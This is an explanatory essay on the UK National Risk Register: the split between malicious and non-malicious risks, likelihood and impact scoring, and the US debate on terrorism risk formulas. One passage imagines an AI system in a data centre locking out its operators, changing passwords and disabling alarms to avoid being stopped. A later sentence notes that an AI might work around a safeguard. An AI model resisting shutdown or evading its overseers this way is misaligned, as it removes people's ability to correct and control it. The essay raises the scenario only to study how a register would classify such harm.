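# National risk registers, the split between malicious and non-malicious risks, and the place of AI loss of control

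## What is a national risk register?

A national risk register is a government's list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Many governments keep one. The United Kingdom has published its register since 2008. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and includes pandemics, river floods, terrorist attacks, a national power cut and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

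The UK's National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The two share a structure and a method, but the NRR omits some details for secrecy. Some matters of conflict between states are too sensitive to list individually, according to the UK government's short companion for new readers, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

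The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register as a planning tool for professionals. The register includes events because they are plausible and would hurt the whole country. It is not a forecast, and most of them will probably not happen in the next few years.

### What the entries describe

The government divides risks into malicious and non-malicious. Malicious risks, which officials also call threats, arise when someone intends harm. Non-malicious risks, usually called hazards, arise without intent, from nature, accident or system failure. For example, the 2026 edition has a new entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure and an older one for the failure of that infrastructure or the loss of drinking water. Either could leave households without water. Satellite services have three entries, covering deliberate disruption,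 accidental disruption and severe space weather. The government estimates the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of non-malicious risks over five.

Floods range from minor to catastrophic, so assessors must first decide how severe a flood to assess. The UK uses the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the 2026 scenario is two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. For a pandemic, the scenario is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. Guidance for assessors, released in evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), calls for a scenario that is "challenging yet plausible" and detailed enough to compare with others. It also mentions two obstacles to assessing a risk at all: a description so specific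 that parts of the method no longer work, and a lack of evidence.

Assessors can choose the wrong scenario. Before 2023, the UK's pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), planners expected a plan for influenza to overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through the air. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced that edition, wrote that the country had not been as prepared for Covid-19 as it should have been. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the approach now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the NSRA's method so that assessors consider several scenarios for a risk, with changes from 2027.

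Everything in the register is an acute risk, meaning a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a major fire. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that erodes security, the economy or way of life over years. The 2026 guide's examples include climate change, antimicrobial resistance (the growing failure of drugs against infections) and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence. Since July 2025, chronic risks have had their own document, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them. At each update of the register, assessors must show how chronic risks contribute to and worsen the acute events within their remit.

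### Who writes the register and who uses it

The Cabinet Office, the UK government's central department, runs the process, but other departments do much of the assessment. Each risk has a risk owner, the department or agency responsible for assessing it and preparing for it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero owns the risk of a national power outage. According to a UK government update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, that department would work with the system operator to restore supply if the grid failed, while other departments would deal with the effects on the services they oversee, such as hospitals and schools.

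Officials first consult experts inside and outside government about which risks belong on the list. The owner of each risk then writes the scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact, and an independently chaired panel of technical and scientific experts challenges the result. In the written answer *National Security* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis says the government also encourages policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at every update. The classified assessment now changes on a rolling basis, so the published register is a snapshot of it.

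The government uses the assessment internally to plan for the gravest risks, including flooding, pandemics, terrorism and armed conflict. It also runs a separate internal exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, to check preparedness for reasonable worst-case scenarios across 23 response capabilities. In 2026 it set up its first dedicated team to challenge that exercise's findings and look for weak points.

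Ministers and officials also rehearse for both hazards and threats. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise the UK has held, rehearsed a hazard. It took three core days and shaped the preparedness strategy that followed in March 2026. The government plans to rehearse a threat in 2027 with Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, a home defence exercise built around hybrid attacks, hostile acts such as sabotage of undersea cables and large cyber attacks on power grids.

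Much of the preparation, though, is the same for malicious and non-malicious risks. No list can include every emergency, so the government also plans for the consequences that many risks share, whatever their cause. This is called cause-agnostic planning. For example, the 2026 guide recommends working generators at critical sites to prepare for power cuts, and a hospital's backup generator is as useful after sabotage as after a storm. National stockpiles and expert response teams are also part of this planning. The register's entries are meant to be a sample of risks, broad enough to show what the country would need in emergencies it doesn't list.

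Local bodies also produce risk registers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main emergency responders to assess the risk of emergencies from time to time, and the London Borough of Hillingdon's *multi agency community risk register* cites this duty as its basis. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, which adapt the national picture to their areas. Local concerns include reservoirs and dams in Derbyshire and the sea in Norfolk. Gloucestershire, which has a technology industry, has the cyber security of local services among its priorities.

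The published register is for a wider audience of businesses, charities, infrastructure operators and academics, who can use it to test their own plans or dispute the government's. It is not intended for the general public, who get separate advice on what to do in an emergency.

An entry in the register gives a risk an owner and a scenario to plan against, which most conceivable disasters lack, but it does not guarantee money or a working plan. Severe space weather was already in the register when the National Audit Office (2026), in *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather*, found that the centre of government had an incomplete understanding of how different sectors would respond to a severe solar storm, and that few simulation exercises had tested the plans. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is now responsible for coordinating this risk.

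### The UK registers from 2008 to 2026

The first public register, in 2008, dealt with civil emergencies. A classified National Risk Assessment already existed by 2010, when the government added a second assessment with a broader reach: the original NSRA. As the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* sets out, this one looked 20 years ahead and took in all national security risks, including events overseas. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, sorted the results into three tiers. The top tier held four priorities:

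- international terrorism, together with a rise in terrorism related to Northern Ireland
- hostile cyber attacks by other states and large-scale cyber crime
- a major accident or natural hazard, such as severe coastal flooding or an influenza pandemic
- an international military crisis that drew in the UK

A high tier did not automatically bring more resources, because some capabilities cost more than others and some already had enough.

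Some of the 2010 entries covered more than one possible cause. One in the second tier was severe disruption to satellite information, "possibly as the result of a deliberate attack by another state". One in the third tier was disruption of oil or gas supplies through war, accident, political upheaval or deliberate manipulation by producers. The 2026 register divides risks by cause much more finely, with three separate satellite entries. Finer entries make it easier to name an owner and describe a scenario, but they also require the assessor to know, or assume, why the service failed.

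The government had merged the civil-emergency and security assessments into a single NSRA by autumn 2022, when officials finished the full assessment behind the 2023 public register. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* says the assessment drew on 25,000 pieces of data. The 2023 register was the first to match the structure and content of the classified assessment. It contained far more declassified material than earlier editions, and it dropped chronic risks so that emergency planners could concentrate on events.

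The UK government published the next edition on 16 January 2025, the first to draw on the rolling assessment. It kept the 2023 edition's total of 89 risks and its nine themes: terrorism; cyber; state threats; geographic and diplomatic risks; accidents and systems failures; natural and environmental hazards; human, animal and plant health; societal risks; and conflict and instability. The themes do not strictly separate risks by intent, although several of their names suggest that they do. The 2025 edition lists "malicious drone incident" under accidents and systems failures, and acknowledges that several risks would fit more than one theme.

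The July 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in all. The Cabinet Office counts seven additions and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, on which the UK now depends less. The documents the government released the same day as the register name eight additions, so the official count presumably groups two together. The new malicious risks are interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems. The other additions are accidental damage to the gas transmission network, disruption to the criminal justice system, national disruption to data infrastructure, and "digital resilience failure". This last risk draws on the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

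The guide's selection of the most significant risks mixes malicious and non-malicious ones. It includes pandemics, loss of drinking water, a national power outage, conflict, terrorism, cyber attacks, digital failure, disrupted space services, flooding and extreme temperatures.

### Harm that no person intended

The distinction between malicious and non-malicious risks depends on whether someone means to cause the harm. For most entries, such as a bombing or a drought, this is clear from the description. CrowdStrike's update did the kind of damage a large cyber attack might do, but investigators could trace it to a mistake.

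Artificial intelligence may produce cases that are harder to classify as malicious or non-malicious. Definitions of loss of control vary, but here it means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible. Misalignment means an AI system behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system may still be under control, since its operators may notice the behaviour and switch the system off. The worry is a system they cannot easily switch off and whose actions serve a goal no one gave it.

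In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, and pointed to its treatment of AI as a chronic risk. His reply leaves open where the register would place a loss-of-control event if the government decided to list one.

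Suppose an AI system in a large data centre locked out its operators because their next command would have ended the task it was running. The operators would find passwords changed, alarms disabled and each repair countered, much as in a cyber attack. Yet there would be no attacker to identify or deter, and an engineer looking for the fault might find every component working as designed. The 2026 register has one entry for a cyber attack on data infrastructure and another for its disruption by other means. This event would fit neither entry well, so it is unclear how a register should treat harm that looks deliberate but that no person intended.

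## How does the UK score malicious and non-malicious risks?

The government scores every risk on its matrix from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. Officials score the impact of a power cut the same way whether a storm or a saboteur causes it. But they estimate the likelihood of accidents and attacks in different ways and over different periods, then put both results on one scale. An assessor therefore has to decide whether a risk is malicious before estimating its likelihood.

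The UK government set out this method in its 2023 register, after what it called the most substantial review of the NSRA since the assessment began. The 2025 edition repeats the text almost unchanged, and the 2026 guide keeps the likelihood bands and the two time windows.

### Likelihood

For a non-malicious risk, the risk owner uses data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. The estimate applies only to that scenario. The score for river flooding, for example, is for a two-week flood of a large urban area, and smaller floods are far more common. Suppose records and models suggest that a flood this bad happens once in fifty years on average, a 2% chance each year. The chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which is in the 5–25% band and scores 4.

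Records of past events are less useful for assessing attacks, because attackers choose when and where to act. According to the UK government's 2025 register, officials instead assess whether anyone intends to carry out the attack, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. They combine these assessments into a single percentage likelihood for the next two years.

The 2023 and 2025 registers give no formula for that step, but assessors could multiply the three probabilities. For example, they might put a 60% chance on a hostile group deciding to attack a water company within two years, a 50% chance on the group having the skill, and a 50% chance on the company's defences failing. The product is 15%, again a score of 4. Real assessments may be less mechanical, and the three judgements are not independent, since a group that knows its target is weak has more reason to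 attack.

The government ties malicious likelihoods to the PHIA yardstick, the scale that UK intelligence analysts use to give words such as "unlikely" a fixed meaning. For both kinds of risk, a chance under 0.2% earns a score of 1, a chance up to 1% a 2, up to 5% a 3, up to 25% a 4, and anything higher a 5. The registers match the yardstick's phrases to these scores:

| PHIA phrase | Register score | Range on the yardstick |
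|---|---|---|
| remote chance | 1, 2 or 3 | 0–5% |
| highly unlikely | 4 | 5–25% |
| unlikely | 5 | 25–35% |
| realistic probability | 5 | 40–50% |
| likely or probable | 5 | 55–75% |
| highly likely | 5 | 80–90% |
| almost certain | 5 | 95–100% |

The two scales match poorly because five of the seven phrases share the top score. An event that an intelligence analyst would call unlikely gets a 5, the same as one that is almost certain. The government justifies this by saying that everything in the assessment is relatively unlikely, so 25% is high by comparison.

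At the low end of the scale, the phrase "remote chance" covers scores 1, 2 and 3. It could mean 4% or 0.1%, a fortyfold difference, so an assessor who has only the phrase cannot choose between the three scores without a number that the yardstick does not supply. Some malicious risks score this low. Both the 2023 and 2025 matrices put strategic hostage taking at 2, which means someone judged its chance over two years to be between 0.2% and 1%. That is a very fine judgement to make about the plans of hostile people, and the published method gives little idea how assessors reach it. A hazard owner with a century of rainfall records can at least count past events.

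### Impact

Intent plays no formal part in the impact score. Assessors rate the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm it could foreseeably cause:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, injuries, illness (mental illness included) and the need for evacuation or shelter
- behaviour, such as public outrage or changes in what people do
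- essential services, from transport and schools to water, energy and banking
- the economy, including working hours lost
- the environment
- security, meaning the effect on police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice
- international effects, such as damage to the UK's relations with other countries, breaches of international law, and displacement of people

The 2023 review added a measure of the government's own ability to deliver services, a lesson from Covid-19, and updated existing ones, such as disruption to education. The scores mainly measure harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Assessors also collect qualitative evidence on whether a scenario would harm vulnerable groups especially badly.

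Both registers publish sample thresholds for three of the measures:

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

Each step up in score raises the upper limit fivefold for deaths and tenfold for cost. The top score has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 200,000 would both score 5 for deaths.

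Duration is often the hardest part to judge. For example, in the new entry for a cyber attack on police systems, the worst effects would probably last several days, but disruption could continue for months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

In 2023 and 2025, the UK government wrote only that it combines the seven impact scores into one. In its 2026 guide it is a little more specific, describing impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. The method of combining scores could make a large difference. A scenario that scores 5 on essential services and 1 on everything else averages about 1.6, which rounds to 2, but it scores 5 if the worst dimension determines the result. The government does not present the 2026 wording as a change of rule, and it may just describe what assessors already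 did.

The water entry shows how much can depend on this stage. The impact score for water infrastructure failure rose from 1, the lowest score, in the 2025 matrix to 5 in 2026. The guide attributes the rise to further analysis, which found much more significant effects on essential services than officials had expected. One dimension could not raise a plain average to 5, so either the new analysis found severe harm in several dimensions or the most severe dimension now has most of the weight.

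The procedure is the same for attacks and accidents, but intent probably still affects the scores on some dimensions. An explosion that kills fifty people is likely to cause more outrage if someone planned it, and it will certainly occupy more police. An attack may therefore score higher on behaviour and security than an accident that does the same physical damage.

Outside experts then challenge the work. The 2023 register says their tasks include filling gaps in the information, identifying uncertainties and long-term trends, and resolving inconsistencies in the impact scores. The list mentions no other scores, though it doesn't rule out questioning a likelihood. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the web version of the 2023 method, describes groups for particular themes such as cyber, groups for kinds of impact, and one group for effects on vulnerable people. The government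 calls all of these "impact review groups". The 2025 edition leaves out this description. The 2026 guide adds that mixing people from industry, charities, universities and local bodies helps to avoid groupthink.

### The matrix

The government plots the two scores on a grid with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* calls the five-by-five design traditional. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity. Each column covers chances five times as high as the one before, so a risk scored 3 for likelihood is roughly five times as likely as one scored 2. On a linear scale, most of the risks in the register would be crowded against the left edge.

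Each score also has a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis, and outside events that might change the result. Each risk's own page shows this uncertainty as lines extending from a dot. The main matrix shows only the risk's number in a cell, so a well-measured flood risk and a guess about a hostile state look equally certain.

For the most sensitive risks, the government hides individual scores by grouping similar risks and plotting their average. In practice this mostly affects attacks. The 2025 register describes conventional attacks on gas, electricity, nuclear and fuel infrastructure separately, but the matrix has a single point for conventional attacks on infrastructure. Accidental failures of the gas supply and the electricity grid each have their own point. The matrix therefore doesn't show whether the gas network is more likely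 to fail through sabotage or through a fault.

Averaging scores on a logarithmic scale can also understate likelihood. Suppose a group contains two attacks, one with a 30% chance (score 5) and one with a 0.1% chance (score 1). The group would be plotted at the average score of 3, which a reader will take to mean 1–5%. But the average of the two chances is about 15%, and the chance that at least one of the attacks happens is about 30%.

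A small change in one attack's score can move the whole group. If four attacks score 4, 4, 3 and 3, the average is 3.5, which rounds to 4. If one of the 4s becomes a 3, the average drops to 3.25, which rounds to 3, and the group moves one column to the left. The point for conventional attacks on infrastructure moved from 4 to 3 between the 2023 and 2025 registers, one of only three score changes the government listed. The move could reflect a small revision like this, a real fall in the threat, or a change in which attacks belong to the group.

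A few malicious risks in the 2025 register do not appear on the matrix, including a conventional attack on the UK mainland and an attack on a NATO ally. The register also removed the matrix for malicious drone incidents, which had a score in 2023.

### Two years and five years

The different time windows for malicious and non-malicious risks are fairly recent. In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* to examine the method used in 2019. According to the review, the public register at the time covered risks that could occur in the next two years, with no separate period for hazards.

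*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, quotes a complaint that the assessment, with its two-year horizon, neglected risks that emerge slowly or are unlikely within that time. The review before the 2023 register extended the horizon to five years for non-malicious risks, on the grounds that officials can assess them with confidence over a longer period. The horizon for malicious risks stayed at two years because, according to the 2026 guide, malicious threats can change much more quickly.

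This is a sensible reason not to forecast attacks five years ahead. However, a two-year percentage is still not comparable with a five-year one, because almost anything is more likely to happen in five years than in two.

A simple formula shows how much difference the window makes. Assume that the rate of a risk is constant, so that each year brings the same chance whatever happened before. If *p* is the chance of at least one event in two years, the chance of no event in two years is 1 − *p*. Five years is two and a half such periods, so the chance of no event in five years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself two and a half times over. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

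five-year chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(5/2)

To go from five years to two, replace the exponent with 2/5.

The imaginary attack on the water company has a 15% chance of happening in two years, so it scores 4 in the register as a malicious risk. Over five years, the formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.85^2.5, or about 33%. A fault or a flood with the same yearly chance of causing the same damage would therefore score 5. The scores differ only because the register assesses malicious and non-malicious risks over different periods.

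The dividing line is the two-year chance that grows to exactly 25% in five years. That is 1 − 0.75^0.4, or about 10.9%. Any malicious risk scored 4 with a chance above this would score 5 on the other window. The same arithmetic works for the lower scores:

| Score for a malicious risk | Chance in two years | Equivalent chance in five years | Two-year chance above which the five-year score is one higher |
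|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.5% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% | 10.9% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 51% | already at the top |

Lengthening the window from two years to five can move a risk up by one column at most, because it multiplies a small chance by about 2.5 and each column is five times as wide as the last. One column is still a sizeable error on this scale, and the longer window would move risks in more than half of each middle column, measured on the logarithmic axis, into the next one. A reader who knows only that an attack scores 4 over two years cannot tell whether it would still score 4 over five.

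The constant rate is an assumption, and the government's reason for using a short window casts doubt on it. If the danger to the water company halved after the second year, perhaps because the hostile group broke up, the five-year chance would be about 25% instead of 33%, right on the line between the two scores. If the danger doubled, the chance would be about 48%. The formula converts the present level of danger to the scale that the register uses for floods, but it cannot forecast what an attacker will do in year four.

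Converting the hazards' five-year likelihoods to two-year ones allows the two kinds of risk to be compared without guessing about future attackers. The once-in-fifty-years flood has a 9.6% chance in five years but only a 4% chance in two, so its score would fall from 4 to 3. The conversion assumes a constant rate, which is easier to justify for hazards than for attacks, at least for hazards that do not change much within five years. On these bands, moving from a two-year window to a five-year one would have raised the flood's score by one, even with no change in its annual likelihood.

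### Is every risk "assessed in the same way"?

The 2026 guide tells new readers that standardised scales and terminology ensure every risk in the register is "assessed in the same way", so businesses and emergency planners can compare threats accurately. However, the same page gives different time windows for malicious and non-malicious risks. The 2023 and 2025 registers also say that the single scale allows like-for-like comparison.

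The claim is partly true. All the risks on the matrix use reasonable worst-case scenarios, the same seven impact dimensions, the same five bands and some form of expert challenge, so the impact scores of an attack and an accident are about as comparable as such scores can be. For likelihood, only the labels on the axis are the same. The percentages are based on different evidence, and a "4" describes different rates, a 5–25% chance in two years for an attack and in five years for an accident.

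The Record, a cyber security news site, took the comparison at face value. It reported that cyber attacks on infrastructure, at 5–25%, were notably less likely than an accidental technological failure in critical financial market infrastructure, at over 25%. The attack figure covered two years, however, and the accident figure covered five. At a constant rate, 5–25% over two years becomes 12–51% over five, which overlaps with "over 25%", so the scores do not show which is more likely. The attack figure is also a group average, which makes the comparison even less precise.

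Local planners use the same bands. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) places terrorist attacks and food contamination on one grid, with the national percentages along the bottom and four ratings from low to critical. If the matrix also uses the national time windows, an attack can appear one likelihood column lower than an accident with the same yearly chance, which may be enough to change its rating.

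## Should attacks and accidents be scored by different methods?

Officials could use simple arithmetic to put attacks and accidents on the same time window, but it is harder to say whether the likelihood of an attack is the same kind of quantity as the likelihood of a flood. If it isn't, a government has good reason to estimate the two by different methods and less reason to plot the results on one axis. Most of the technical argument about this took place in the United States between 2008 and 2011, over how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked terrorism risks.

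### Attackers adapt

Unlike a flood, an attacker can study a target's defences and then choose a different target, weapon or date, so protecting one site may increase the danger to another. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, explains that analysts tend to overstate the benefit of a defence if they ignore this switching and understate it if they ignore deterrence.

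The record of past attacks is also short, and it goes out of date as attackers learn. In *Threat-Based Approach to Risk*, French, Kim and Vasilev (2008) describe how DHS tried to compare terrorist threats to infrastructure each year without relying on such a record. They accept that there have been too few attacks to calculate a statistically significant probability. Intelligence analysts instead scored how serious each threat was and used the score in place of a probability. A group's current capability scored 0 if there was no evidence that it could carry out the attack, 2 if analysts suspected it could, and 4 if credible intelligence confirmed it could do so inside the United States. The analysts also scored the group's efforts to acquire the capability, its general interest in a sector such as energy, and any specific plan to attack that sector.

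Flood forecasters neither have nor need evidence about attackers, but leaving it out makes rankings of attacks less reliable. French and colleagues criticise methods that rank attacks only by the target's vulnerability and the likely damage, because these methods overstate the risk of attacks that no group is able to carry out. An organisation might then neglect less dramatic attacks that are much more likely.

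British officials also assess intent, capability and vulnerability, but they convert the result into a percentage. French and colleagues warned against forcing intelligence into a highly quantified model, arguing that sparse data make its precision artificial. The UK's broad likelihood bands reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because assessors still have to choose a band.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

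The formula that DHS used for terrorism was:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The risk of an attack can be scored as an expected loss by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attempted attack succeeds) and consequence (the loss if it succeeds). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that formulas like this can misdirect spending on protection. One of his objections was that multiplying the three numbers ignores correlations between them.

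An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose an assessor thinks two water companies each have a 20% chance of being attacked within two years, and that a successful attack on either would cost £100 million. At the southern company, an attack would succeed 70% of the time. At the northern company, the defences are equally likely to be sound, giving an attack a 10% chance of success, or neglected, giving it a 90% chance. The assessor cannot tell which, and so uses the average of 50%. The formula gives:

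- southern company: 0.2 × 0.7 × £100m = £14m
- northern company: 0.2 × 0.5 × £100m = £10m

Now suppose the hostile group can find out whether the northern company has neglected its defences, and will attack only if it has. The 20% chance of an attack is then really a 40% chance if the defences are neglected and no chance if they are sound. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × £100m, or £18m, which makes the northern company the greater risk. The missing £8m comes from the covariance, a measure of how far threat and vulnerability rise and fall together:

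average of (threat × vulnerability) = average threat × average vulnerability + covariance

If the danger were lightning instead, the covariance would be zero, because lightning is equally likely whether or not anyone has maintained the alarms. Other accidents can have correlated causes, since a company that neglects its pumps may neglect the backup pumps too. But engineers can look for that pattern in maintenance records, and nobody times the main pumps' failure to coincide with the backups' failure.

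The error in this example would not change the score on the UK's scale, since 10% and 18% chances of a successful attack both score 4. At well-defended sites the error can be much larger. Suppose an intruder could get into a control room on only one day in twenty, and there is a 30% chance that someone will attempt it within two years. The chance of a successful attack is 1.5% (a score of 3) if the attempt comes on a random day, but 30% (a score of 5) if the intruder waits for a day when they can get in.

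Cox instead proposed a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence based on these predictions. SecurityInfoWatch, a trade news site, quoted his conclusion that such models "appear valuable as practical approaches to antiterrorism risk analysis".

### Can analysts put a probability on an attack?

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended using probabilities to assess terrorism risk. Probabilistic risk analysis grew out of engineering, where analysts used it to estimate, for example, the chance of a nuclear reactor accident. Ezell and colleagues accepted that terrorists, unlike nature, may adapt to defences, and they suggested game theory as an additional tool. But they argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time. An engineer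 who cannot see whether a pipe has corroded can still estimate the chance that it will burst. Ezell and colleagues saw no fundamental difference between this and estimating the chance of an attack. They also thought expected loss was a useful first indicator of terrorism risk.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker, unlike a pipe, can respond to experts' estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. If he avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, he will choose the middle one. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might copy the experts' first choice, whatever it was, in which case a random ranking would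 have been just as accurate.

The defender can reduce this problem by keeping the estimates secret, as the UK does with its most sensitive scores. Brown and Cox therefore gave a second example in which the attacker never sees the estimates. The attacker is choosing between attacks A and B, say on two port cities. Everyone believes that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either protect one city heavily, reducing the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, reducing the deaths in either to 200,000.

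B is the attacker's better option, so a conventional analysis concludes that he will choose it and that the defender should protect B heavily. But suppose he can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and he attacks B. There is a 40% chance that it would not, and he attacks A, with a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is:

- protecting B heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
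- protecting both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender does better by preparing for what the attacker might discover. But if research could change the attacker's estimates only slightly, the defender would do better to protect B. So the probability of each attack depends on the attacker's opportunities for research, which the defender may know nothing about.

Records of past attacks can mislead a defender in a similar way. Brown and Cox made up this set of figures:

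| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For either group of attackers, type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type A. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that type A attacks are four times as likely to succeed, and will strengthen the defences against them. If attackers respond by switching to type B, more of their attacks will succeed than before.

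Ezell answered in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) responded that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

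Brown and Cox also questioned how well experts can predict attacks. Citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, they claimed that expert probabilities for political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to an American defence forecasting programme that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that programme by S. P. O'Brien, who had found that a naive model could come close to the target by relying largely on what had happened before. Such a model misses the start of every new conflict, which is the kind of event a register has to deal with.

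Brown and Cox are right that the formula cannot be trusted in general, but their examples do not show how often or how badly it misleads analysts in practice. In the port example, the better plan saves only about 7% more lives, which is probably less than the error in the original probabilities. Their objection also matters more for a patient, well-informed attacker, such as a hostile state, than for someone who picks the nearest crowd. Ezell is right that a government with a limited budget needs some estimate of which attacks are likely. But acting on an estimate of an attack's likelihood may make the estimate wrong, which does not happen with an estimate of rainfall.

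### Comparing terrorism with natural hazards

The National Research Council committee agreed with Cox that threat, vulnerability and consequence depend on each other when the adversary is intelligent. It therefore accepted that risk is a function of the three, but not that it is simply their product. It advised DHS to consider replacing fixed attack probabilities with ones that change as analysts observe the adversary. It was also cautious about the alternatives, because nobody had yet developed full game-theory models for problems of realistic complexity and the models' assumptions were open to question.

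A National Research Council committee reviewed six of the Department of Homeland Security's models and processes. It said the models for natural hazards were near the state of the art, used extensive data and had passed tests against real events. It considered none of the other methods adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable.

The committee also advised DHS against putting all its risks into one analysis with a common measure, writing that terrorism and natural disasters "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk". It recommended comparative analysis, in which officials study different risks side by side without converting them to a single measure. The UK's matrix is somewhere between these approaches, because it scores all risks on common scales for likelihood and impact but does not multiply the two into a total. The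 committee's advice suggests that the likelihood scale is weaker than the impact scale, because assessors cannot test a percentage for an attack as they can for a flood.

The committee was more hopeful about using a single analysis to choose between ways of reducing risk, since one investment may help against both storms and terrorists. This can make it less important to estimate the chance of an attack precisely. Suppose a set of generators costs £10 million and would halve the £300 million cost of a regional power cut. If storms have a 10% chance of causing such a power cut in the next five years, the generators save an expected £15 million, so they are worth buying whatever the chance of sabotage. If they cost £20 million, they are worth buying only if protection against sabotage saves at least another £5 million in expectation, which requires a chance of sabotage of about 3.3% over the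 same five years. Intelligence analysts would only have to judge whether the chance was above or below that.

### Is malice the right dividing line?

Some accidents and natural disasters are as hard to estimate as attacks. The National Research Council gave the example of the delta east of San Francisco, where some 1,800 km of fragile levees and channels protect farmland and fresh water. A large earthquake could breach many kilometres of levee and let in salt water. Operators might then have to close the intakes of an aqueduct that carries 60% of the Los Angeles region's fresh water, and in a bad year the supply might not resume for nine months. Nothing like this has happened before, so past records do not give its probability, and the council's committee thought that analysing it had much in common with analysing terrorism.

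The evidence for malicious risks is not always worse than the evidence for non-malicious ones. Common kinds of cyber crime happen often enough for analysts to count them, while a failure that cascades through several utilities may have no precedent. If a lack of data were the only reason for separate methods, it would be better to divide risks by how much data each has.

The adaptive-adversary argument justifies treating attacks differently because attackers can respond to defences, but that ability does not strictly require malice. Terrorists adapt deliberately, while bacteria adapt more slowly and mindlessly by evolving resistance to antibiotics. An AI system pursuing a goal might also find its way around a safeguard without any intent to cause harm. A register that divides risks by intent will therefore usually class adaptive risks as attacks, but will place some of them elsewhere.

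### What the UK's reviewers recommended

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes the 2019 NSRA, which covered more than 130 risks, and recommends improvements. The Academy consulted more than 130 people and organisations that owned risks or used the results. The Academy reported limited confidence in the likelihoods of malicious risks because the threat changes so fast. Some of those consulted likened assessing different risks to "comparing apples and oranges". Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to challenge the work, since it cut off threat analysts from emergency responders.

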